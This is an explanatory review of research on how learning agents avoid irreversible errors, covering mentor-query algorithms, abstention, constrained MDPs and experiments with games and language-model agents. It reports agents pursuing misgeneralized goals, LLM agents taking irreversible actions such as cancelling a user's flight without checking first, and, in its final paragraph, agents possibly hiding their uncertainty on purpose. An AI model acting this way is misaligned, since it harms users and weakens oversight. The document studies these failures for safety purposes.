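σ-smoothness is harder to satisfy in deterministic environments. If an action leads to a state with certainty, that state needs a baseline probability of at least σ, so actions can lead to at most 1/σ different states in total. With σ = 0.01, that is 100 states, and an agent could simply ask the mentor once in each. The steering robot can reach infinitely many positions, so it is not σ-smooth for any σ above 0. Noise does help in this case. If each move misses its target by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, the next position is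 spread evenly over a tenth of the path, so σ = 0.1 is enough away from the edges under a uniform baseline.

Without noise, the steering robot would have to rely on finite Littlestone dimension, but an operator who switches at an unknown cutoff belongs to a class whose Littlestone dimension is infinite. The robot would then meet neither of Theorem 10's two learning conditions, so the theorem would not cover it even with the weaker condition on later reward.

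## Can irreparable errors be avoided without this mentor or this assumption?

Heaven or Hell shows that an agent can't learn safely from its own trials alone. Plaut and colleagues add a mentor, and local generalization lets the agent apply the mentor's answers to similar situations. Other researchers have instead given the agent a list of possible worlds, a way to test its plans, a policy known to be safe, or the option of doing nothing.

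### Asking for help with a list of possible worlds

A Bayesian agent starts with a set of hypotheses about how the world works, gives each a probability, and updates the probabilities as it observes what happens. It can then work out what a mentor's answer implies about situations it hasn't asked about, without measuring distances between situations.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a regret bound for such an agent in environments with finitely many states and actions. The prior gives equal probability to N hypotheses, one of which must be exactly right. Each hypothesis describes where every action leads and how the mentor behaves.

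The mentor may act at random, but it must never take an action that lowers the best reward achievable in the long run, and in every state it must take an optimal action with probability greater than some ε > 0. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. It discards hypotheses that have become very improbable, at a small risk of discarding the true one. Any action the mentor might take is safe by the first condition, so before each action the agent checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking that action. If not, the agent lets the mentor act.

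Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can outperform its mentor. Suppose the operator at the stream wades on only 10% of the days when wading is safe and otherwise takes the bridge. With the rewards from the previous section, the operator earns 0.81 per round on average, while the best policy earns 0.9. If depths are rounded to give finitely many states, Kosoy's agent approaches 0.9. By Plaut and colleagues' definition of regret for MDPs, an agent that earned 0.81 would have no regret. But an operator who never waded would violate Kosoy's second condition, and the agent would have no evidence that wading was safe.

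Asking the mentor in every round is not enough in this setting. Kosoy points out that if all actions are safe, even a mentor who acts completely at random meets both conditions. An agent that always asked would then earn no more than that mentor.

The guarantee is for an endless run in which each reward counts γ times as much as the one before. A γ of 0.999999 corresponds to planning about a million rounds ahead. Average regret is of order (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of queries is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), so this γ gives 0.03 and 32, ignoring constants. But the regret bound also contains a factor of N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, the regret bound is uninformative unless the agent plans at least a million rounds ahead, and with 1,000 hypotheses the minimum is 10^18 rounds.

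Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a much larger set of hypotheses. Their prior can cover every computable world, including worlds in which the next observation depends on the whole history. A second prior covers the mentor's possible policies. The first prior must include the true world and the second must include the mentor's actual policy, but that policy needs no other property.

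The agent adds possible worlds to a set, from most to least probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of these worlds. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it draws one world and one mentor policy at random from its beliefs and calculates the expected reward the mentor would get there. If this exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by more than a random margin, the agent lets the mentor act. It also asks whenever its worst-case reward is zero.

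Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. However, this result compares the two from the agent's current situation, so it can hold even after the agent has caused a disaster. They prove separately that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is unlikely to be the first to cause a given event that has never happened.

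The proof uses a copy of the true world in which reward drops to zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the copy and the true world predict the same observations, so no evidence can count against the copy. If the copy is among the worlds the agent considers, the worst-case reward after causing the event is zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor instead.

The designers don't have to describe the event, but a computer must be able to detect it within limits that depend on the set of worlds. The designers choose β, and the probability that the agent causes the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior probability. If that prior probability is one in a million, β must be at least 0.99999999 to guarantee a risk of at most 1%.

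This agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter don't guarantee that it will reach the best possible reward, and they give no bounds for any finite number of rounds. They also acknowledge that the agent's calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of worlds.

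Plaut and colleagues object that a Bayesian agent needs a prior that contains the true world, or something close to it, and a practical way to update that prior. Their own algorithms have similar weaknesses, because they need the right policy class and a list of policies that can be too long to store. The algorithms' advantage is that they model only the mentor. A single cutoff can describe an operator's policy at the stream, whereas a model of the world must also describe the current. But an agent that learns only from the mentor's answers cannot find out that another policy would get more reward.

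### Testing plans before acting

A helper who doesn't know the right action may still be able to show the agent where its plan would lead. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (2019), the agent can request a roll-out, which is a trial run of a policy it specifies. Over T rounds, the algorithm has regret of order √T in a large class of multichain MDPs and needs about log T steps of roll-outs. For a million rounds, these figures are 1,000 and 14 before constants. The algorithm did better than two standard exploration algorithms in small grid worlds.

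Plaut and colleagues point out that both bounds also depend on a parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, this dependence makes the regret and the number of roll-outs grow linearly with T.

Someone also has to run the trials, either in an accurate simulator or at their own risk. A few trials may not reveal rare dangers. Wading at a depth of 0.6 has a 0.2% chance of wrecking the robot, so a 95% chance of seeing a wreck requires about 1,500 trial crossings. An operator who already knows the stream can give the right answer immediately.

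In an older proposal for bandit learning with catastrophes, posted on an online forum, the agent deliberately searches for rare dangers during training. Catastrophic choices do no harm in this phase because they happen in a simulation or because human overseers only judge them. The agent draws many of its training situations from a guess about where each policy is dangerous. If the guess gives every truly dangerous situation at least a fixed fraction of its correct probability, the agent needs far fewer samples than if it waited to meet these situations by chance. After training, it must choose one policy to use in the real world. The guarantee fails if the guess leaves out a danger, and the method doesn't help an agent that must learn while it acts.

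### Starting from a policy known to be safe

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning often use constrained MDPs, in which the agent earns rewards but must keep its expected cost below a limit. Some assume that the agent knows from the start which actions break the limit.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume less in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. Their agent acts for K episodes in an environment with finitely many states and returns to the start after each one. It observes noisy rewards and costs and knows one policy whose expected cost per episode, c, is strictly below the limit τ.

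The agent follows this policy until it has enough data to be confident that the policy's cost is well within the limit. From then on, to stay within the limit, it deliberately overestimates the cost of every policy by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, and rules out any policy whose estimate exceeds τ. Among the rest, it picks the one with the highest estimated reward. It overestimates rewards too, which encourages it to try unfamiliar policies.

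With high probability, the agent stays within the limit τ in every episode, and its regret over K episodes is of order √K/(τ − c), ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the environment. If the agent knows that some policy has cost c but not which one, a different algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a fixed amount, regardless of the number of episodes. Earlier algorithms with similar regret allowed the excess to grow like √K.

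The limit applies to expected cost, so staying within it doesn't rule out catastrophes. Suppose a wreck has a cost of 1, nothing else has a cost, and τ is 0.01. An agent that runs a 1% risk of a wreck in every episode stays within the limit, but would have about ten wrecks over 1,000 episodes.

τ would have to shrink faster than 1/K to guarantee that the expected number of wrecks over all K episodes goes to zero. The gap between τ and c would then also be smaller than 1/K, so the regret bound would grow faster than K^(3/2). This bound would be uninformative, because total reward can grow only in proportion to K. The method therefore suits harms that a reset can repair, or risks that the designers are willing to take repeatedly.

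### Doing nothing when in doubt

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent with no mentor. They argue that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical, and that even when help will eventually come, the agent may have to stay safe until it does.

In each round, the agent observes an input and either commits, which means following a policy it learned earlier, or abstains. The inputs are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, while abstaining always earns 0. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward when it commits and gets no feedback when it abstains.

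The agent also knows that committing earns a positive reward at the origin of the input space, which represents the conditions in which it learned its policy. Inputs farther from the origin are less familiar. The reward for committing is Lipschitz continuous with constant L, so it can fall without limit as inputs get farther from the origin, but only gradually.

Suppose a robot has learned to wade in calm streams, and the input measures how far today's conditions are from those. Wading earns 1 minus this distance, so L is 1. The robot should wade at a distance of 0.5 but stay at home at a distance of 50, where wading would earn −49. Its regret compares it with a robot that chooses the better option every day.

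Standard bandit algorithms begin by trying every action, which can be disastrous here. Suppose the chance that an input is at least a distance d from the origin is 1/d, for every d of 1 or more. The first input is within 100 of the origin in 99% of runs, but the average distance is infinite. Theorem 4.1 shows that whenever the average distance is infinite, there is a reward function for which any agent that always commits in the first round has infinite expected regret. In this example, the robot's own reward function is such a function. Liaw and Plaut add that the same is true of an agent that first abstains for a fixed number of rounds, or that commits in the first round with some fixed probability.

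Caution doesn't help if every input is very unfamiliar. In Theorem 4.2, all inputs lie at distance T from the origin, and wading earns either 1 or 1 − LT every time. The robot can find out which only by wading. With T = 1,000 and L = 1, a robot that wades even once loses 999 if wading is dangerous, and a robot that never wades misses out on 1,000 if wading is harmless. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is about 500 or more whatever it does. Regret therefore grows linearly with T in at least one of the two cases. (The last line of the printed proof includes an extra factor that could be zero, but the theorem holds without it.)

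When inputs come from a fixed distribution, the agent can do better with the following rule, where n is the number of input coordinates:

1. Draw a ball of radius log T around the origin, and cover it with small cubes of width T^(−1/(n+2)).
2. If the input lies outside these cubes, abstain.
3. Otherwise, estimate the highest average reward that committing in this cube could plausibly have, given the rewards seen there so far. If even this is negative, abstain.
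4. If not, commit and record the reward.

The estimate in step 3 is the average observed reward in the cube, plus a margin for noise that shrinks with more observations, plus the most the reward can vary within the cube. The agent needs to know L, T and the noise level. With no observations the margin is infinite, so the agent always commits the first time it meets a cube.

With one coordinate and a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8 and each cube is an interval of width 0.01. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1. At a distance of 2, where wading earns −1, the robot wades about 115 times in the same interval before it gives up. At a distance of 13, where wading earns −12, it usually gives up after one attempt.

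Theorem 5.2 bounds expected regret, up to constant factors, by

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (log T)^(n+1) + T × P(log T)

where σ² measures the noise and P(R) is the probability that an input lies at least a distance R from the origin. The first term covers the cost of learning inside the ball. The second covers the rewards that the agent misses by abstaining outside it, which are at most 1 per round. For any fixed distribution, P(log T) goes to zero as T grows, so regret is sublinear.

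An agent that always abstains has regret of at most T, so the bound is informative only once it falls below T, which can take many rounds. Ignoring constants, the first term doesn't fall below T until about 25 million rounds with one coordinate and about 10^20 with two. The second term can also shrink slowly. In the example where the chance of a distance of at least d is 1/d, about 7% of inputs lie outside the ball in a run of a million rounds, and about 5% in a run of a billion.

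Inside the ball, the robot isn't very cautious. There are about 280 intervals between distances of 11 and 13.8, and the robot wades at least once in each one it meets, losing at least 10 each time. If it meets them all, it loses about 3,200. With L = 1, a loss of 12 at a distance of 13 implies that wading is harmful at every distance in this range, but the robot applies what it observes in one interval only to that interval. Liaw and Plaut suggest sharing information between neighbouring cubes as a possible improvement.

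The ball's radius also grows with the horizon, from 13.8 for a million rounds to 20.7 for a billion. A longer run gives the agent more time to make up for losses, so it can tolerate larger ones. Algorithm 1 of the ICML paper, by contrast, becomes more cautious as the horizon grows.

Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this difference. In their model, a loss of T in one round makes regret linear for that run, but any given loss becomes negligible if the horizon is long enough. A longer horizon does not repair a wrecked robot, and they suggest that future work could use traps instead of large losses.

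A learner without a mentor still needs a good measure of distance. Unlike local generalization, the Lipschitz condition rules out sudden jumps in danger, such as the strong current at the stream. The model also assumes that doing nothing is always safe, which is true of a robot that can stay at home but not of a car in the middle of a motorway.

### The approaches side by side

| Approach | State space | Source of safety | Guarantee | Main cost |
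|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinite | Mentor's answers for similar situations | Nearly as safe as the mentor, and nearly as much reward | Known policy class, and weak bounds with many coordinates |
| Kosoy | Finite | Mentor who takes only safe actions | Close to the best possible reward | Short list of hypotheses, one of them exactly right |
| Cohen and Hutter | Any computable world | Worst-case planning and a mentor | Eventually matches the mentor, and rarely causes unprecedented events | Infeasible calculations, and no finite-time bounds |
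| *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* | Finite | Trial runs of the agent's own plans | Regret of order √T | Somewhere to run the trials, and linear regret in the worst case |
| Liu and colleagues | Finite | Policy known to be safe | Expected cost within the limit in every episode | Resets, and some risk in every episode |
| Liaw and Plaut | Infinite | Option to abstain | Sublinear regret | Large losses while learning, and independent inputs |

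## What would a real system have to supply?

In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues call their algorithm "not ready for practical usage". It needs a great deal of computing power, a reliable measure of unfamiliarity, a description of each situation in a few numbers, a known policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and a mentor who always answers. Plaut sees the theorems mainly as support for a simpler method of following an ordinary learning algorithm most of the time and asking for help in unfamiliar situations. Experiments with video games, simulated robots and language models give some idea of how hard each requirement is to meet.

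### The research agenda behind the theorems

Plaut's agenda starts from the idea that if an AI system behaves well in training but causes harm in use, the conditions have probably changed. For example, neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals.

Plaut argues that more varied training helps but can't solve the problem, because no training covers every situation. Suppose a robot has learned to make coffee on an empty counter and now finds a vase in the way. Its training doesn't show whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral, so it can't work out the right action. A human who watched it constantly could tell it what to do, but this becomes impractical as the number of systems grows. Plaut therefore wants the agent to notice when it is uncertain, and then ask for help or do something safe. The theorems assume that the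 agent can recognize unfamiliar situations, and they address what it should do once it has recognized one.

### The CoinRun study

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which the agent jumps over gaps and enemies to reach a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the far right. When the coin is somewhere else, an agent trained on these levels ignores it and runs to the right-hand wall. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used CoinRun in the first experimental demonstrations of agents that skillfully pursue the wrong goal.

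Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could prevent this. They trained two agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The first trained on the standard levels, and the second, which served as the mentor, trained on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and could ask for the mentor's action at any step. The researchers compared rules for when to ask, matching them on how often the agent asked.

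Five of the rules used the probabilities the agent's network gave each action. The agent asked when its top action or its chosen action had a low probability or a low raw score, or when the probabilities were spread widely over the actions. The cutoffs came from the training levels. For instance, the agent might ask whenever its top probability was lower than in 80% of training steps.

All five rules did better than never asking, and they performed about equally well. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of a level, which was the difference from training. Missing the coin does no harm in CoinRun, but if it were a catastrophe, the queries at the wall would come too late.

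Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map training observations close to a central point and flags new observations that land far from it. It barely beat the five rules with the raw image, and did better with features from the agent's own network. But an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as one with Deep SVDD and much better than one with any of the five rules. The researchers suspect that random asking works because some of the help arrives early in the level.

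To see how much room for improvement remained, Trinh and colleagues trained two decision-makers directly on the test levels with the mentor present, which a real system usually couldn't do. Both far outperformed every other rule, and even the mentor playing alone. The first received the raw image and queried the mentor 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal features. It queried the mentor 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without, mainly near ledges, where the coin often lay. The researchers infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all.

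### Distances that miss the danger

This finding shows how local generalization can fail in practice. Suppose an agent uses its internal features to measure the distance between situations, and two situations differ only in the position of the coin. The distance between them is then zero, even though the mentor stops for the coin in one and jumps onward in the other. Local generalization would require both actions to be equally safe, and no value of L can satisfy that requirement if missing the coin is a catastrophe.

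Moving the coin changes only a few pixels of the raw image, while a new background changes far more. The agent would keep asking the mentor about harmless scenery, and L would have to be very large to allow for the coin.

In the ICML paper, Plaut and colleagues leave open whether standard detectors measure distances that satisfy local generalization. The CoinRun results suggest that some don't, but those results aren't a direct test of Algorithm 1. Deep SVDD measures how far a situation is from the training data as a whole, whereas Algorithm 1 looks for the nearest case in which the mentor took the action the agent is about to take. The CoinRun agent also didn't learn from the mentor's answers, and Plaut suggests next trying an agent that does.

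Plaut also describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and others, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. The two best rules were to ask with a fixed probability at each step and to ask when the top action's probability is low. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask. Under the fixed-probability rule, the longer the agent plays without success, the more likely it is to have asked. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall is harmless, and proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies if it reaches the wrong goal.

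In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid puzzles, 11 video games and 5 simulated robot tasks. They evaluated more than 2,600 rules for when to hand control to a mentor and when to take it back. Each method had to choose its rule before the agent had worked with the mentor, so to predict how well a rule would do, they had the trained agent stand in for the mentor and a less trained version stand in for the agent. The final score was the reward minus a penalty for using the mentor's time, combined over several penalty sizes.

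No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on action scores or probabilities did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD did better in the 2024 CoinRun study. A detector's success on one task is therefore not a safe reason to choose it for another. In 10 environments, a neural network trained with the mentor under test conditions produced substantially better rules than the other methods, which suggests that those methods were limited to rules that were too simple.

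### A short description that leaves nothing out

A real system needs to describe each situation with few coordinates, because the theorems' bounds weaken quickly as the number of coordinates grows. A CoinRun image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colors, or 12,288 numbers. With the JMLR paper's settings and a million rounds, an agent that used these numbers as its coordinates would make random queries in 99.9% of rounds.

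The natural solution is a neural network that compresses its observations into a few features, but the CoinRun agent's features were of this kind and left out the coin. Trinh and colleagues attribute this to training with PPO, which gives the agent no reason to represent anything that doesn't immediately affect its reward. In training, the coin and the wall were always in the same place, so the agent could do well without telling them apart. Danesh and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 of 19 environments. When they trained decision-makers with the mentor present, those whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those that used only the agent's internal features or action scores.

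Sometimes the information an agent needs never reaches it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) studied language-model agents that were about to make an irreversible change to a record. When a search returned only the first matching record and gave no sign of others, the newest models acted as if there were only one. A better anomaly detector wouldn't help, because nothing the agent sees is unusual. The paper recommends that the search tool either list every competing record or check the user's details itself. When the tool checked the customer's street, agents completed nearly as many tasks as when only one customer matched, as long as the user was truthful and knew the street.

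### A large enough policy class, and examples in advance

None of these experiments used a policy class known to contain the mentor's policy. The usual substitute is a large neural network, which can represent many different policies. But for common kinds of network, the VC dimension is at least about as large as the number of adjustable weights. With a million weights, one coordinate and L = 1, the JMLR paper's bound on added risk doesn't fall below 1 until the horizon exceeds 10^31 rounds, even ignoring constants. Networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, so the true added risk may be much lower than the theorem guarantees.

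Plaut and colleagues think their bounds could improve significantly if the agent started with an offline data set (examples collected in advance), because its queries would no longer have to cover the whole space.

For the robot at the stream, a thousand evenly spaced examples of the operator's choices would make almost every depth familiar from the start. That would save at most about 1,000 of the 33,500 queries allowed by the JMLR bound, because most of the queries are random ones that train the learner. The examples could replace the random queries too, but only if they were typical of the depths the robot will meet. With more coordinates, examples could save more queries, but covering the space would also take many more examples.

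Even a little variety in the examples can help. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with the training coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then learned to find coins anywhere. But the researchers already knew they needed to vary the coin's position.

### A mentor who answers in time

Plaut and colleagues describe the agent as gradually becoming self-sufficient, but its rate of random queries doesn't fall during a run. With Algorithm 1 and a horizon of a million rounds, the robot makes random queries in 10% of rounds throughout the run. The rate is lower only with a longer horizon. If each answer takes the operator 30 seconds, 100,000 random queries take about 830 hours.

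Many queries could be answered later, though. In the JMLR paper's algorithm, the answer to a random query only trains the learner. If the input is familiar, the agent takes the learner's recommended action whatever the mentor answers. The operator could answer these queries in a batch at the end of the day, but the proof doesn't allow for delays, and the learner would probably make more mistakes. Only queries about unfamiliar inputs need an answer before the agent acts. The robot would make at most about 1,900 of those in a million rounds.

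While it waits for an urgent answer, the agent needs something safe to do. The simplest option is to quit the task. Plaut and collaborators tested this with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved software tools. Another language model rated each run for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3. When the instructions mentioned that the agent could quit, average safety rose by 0.17. With instructions to quit in certain cases, such as when the agent couldn't rule out negative consequences, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Plaut acknowledges that any reminder to be careful might have had the same effect.

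One objection is that there may be too many agents for each supervisor. Plaut replies that, at least in high-stakes settings, people shouldn't deploy agents they can't at least partly supervise, but admits that commercial pressure may lead them to do so anyway.

### Mentors who make mistakes

Plaut and colleagues write in the ICML paper that if a high-stakes application has no mentor who is almost always safe, perhaps nobody should build it.

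The experiments with games and robots can't show whether people meet this standard, because the mentors were computer programs. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated mentors may not reflect the variability and biases of human ones. They also warn that frequent queries could burden human operators.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a study of language models, gives a little evidence about how often people agree. It describes 156 situations in which an AI agent is about to do something for a user, such as delete a file. Three computer science students judged whether the agent should act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. All three agreed on 79 situations, two of the three agreed on 70, and no two agreed on the remaining 7. The students were judging when an agent should ask, not acting as mentors. Still, the theorems require answers that fit a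 single policy, and the students' disagreements suggest that a system may not get such answers if it sends each query to whichever supervisor is free.

Algorithm 1 can tolerate an occasional mistake by the operator. Suppose the operator once mistakenly wades at a depth of 0.9, and the robot stores this answer. With a familiarity threshold of 0.0001, wading then counts as familiar at depths between 0.8999 and 0.9001, a range that includes about 200 of every million crossings. Even there, the robot wades without asking only if Hedge recommends it, which is unlikely once Hedge has received enough correct answers.

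Consistent errors are more serious. If the operator gets tired and always wades at night, and the robot's input includes the time of day, the robot may learn to do the same. This would still be success under the theorems, because their only benchmark for the robot is the operator.

Sometimes the mentor can't tell which action is safe. Plaut argues that the agent should still leave risky decisions to the supervisor, who may choose to take the risk. This settles who is responsible but doesn't make the decision safer. An AI mentor might be faster or know more, but Plaut points out that it could also fail in unfamiliar situations.

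### Agents that are confident and wrong

An agent that relies on its own sense of uncertainty won't ask for help when it is confidently wrong. Plaut and two collaborators studied uncertainty in 15 language models answering multiple-choice questions from five data sets. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability the model gave to its answer was a poor estimate of its chance of being right, and more capable models were no better. But answers with higher probabilities were more often right, and this pattern was stronger in more capable models. That is encouraging, because an agent that asks for help below some cutoff only needs the probabilities to rank answers roughly correctly. However, multiple-choice questions are much simpler than long tasks with real consequences.

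In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The two tasks in each pair differed in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and hold back in the other. The best model got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should. In one example, the user asked the agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. Some models canceled the flight before discovering that no suitable seat was available, and the user had no flight by the time they reported the problem.

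Pochampally compared what ten language models said about asking the user with what they did. In each of 48 situations, a model first judged a proposed action and later carried out the task itself with software tools. Every model chose to ask less often when it was acting. The largest drop, in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, was from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When judging, the models chose to act less often if the action was irreversible, by between 17 and 63 percentage points depending on the model.

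The models did much better when Pochampally gave them explicit rules for when to ask, and the three tested this way followed the rules with 97% to 100% accuracy. This favors the approach of Plaut and colleagues, whose algorithms use a fixed rule instead of the learner's confidence. But someone has to supply the measure of similarity that the rule relies on, and a poor measure can make a dangerous situation look familiar.

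A capable agent with its own goals might also hide its uncertainty on purpose. Plaut accepts this and replies that asking for help is meant to be part of training an agent, not a way to catch one that is already uncooperative. The aim is an agent that is unsure of its true objective and so has a reason to ask. The theorems assume the agent follows the algorithm exactly, so they don't show how to train such an agent.
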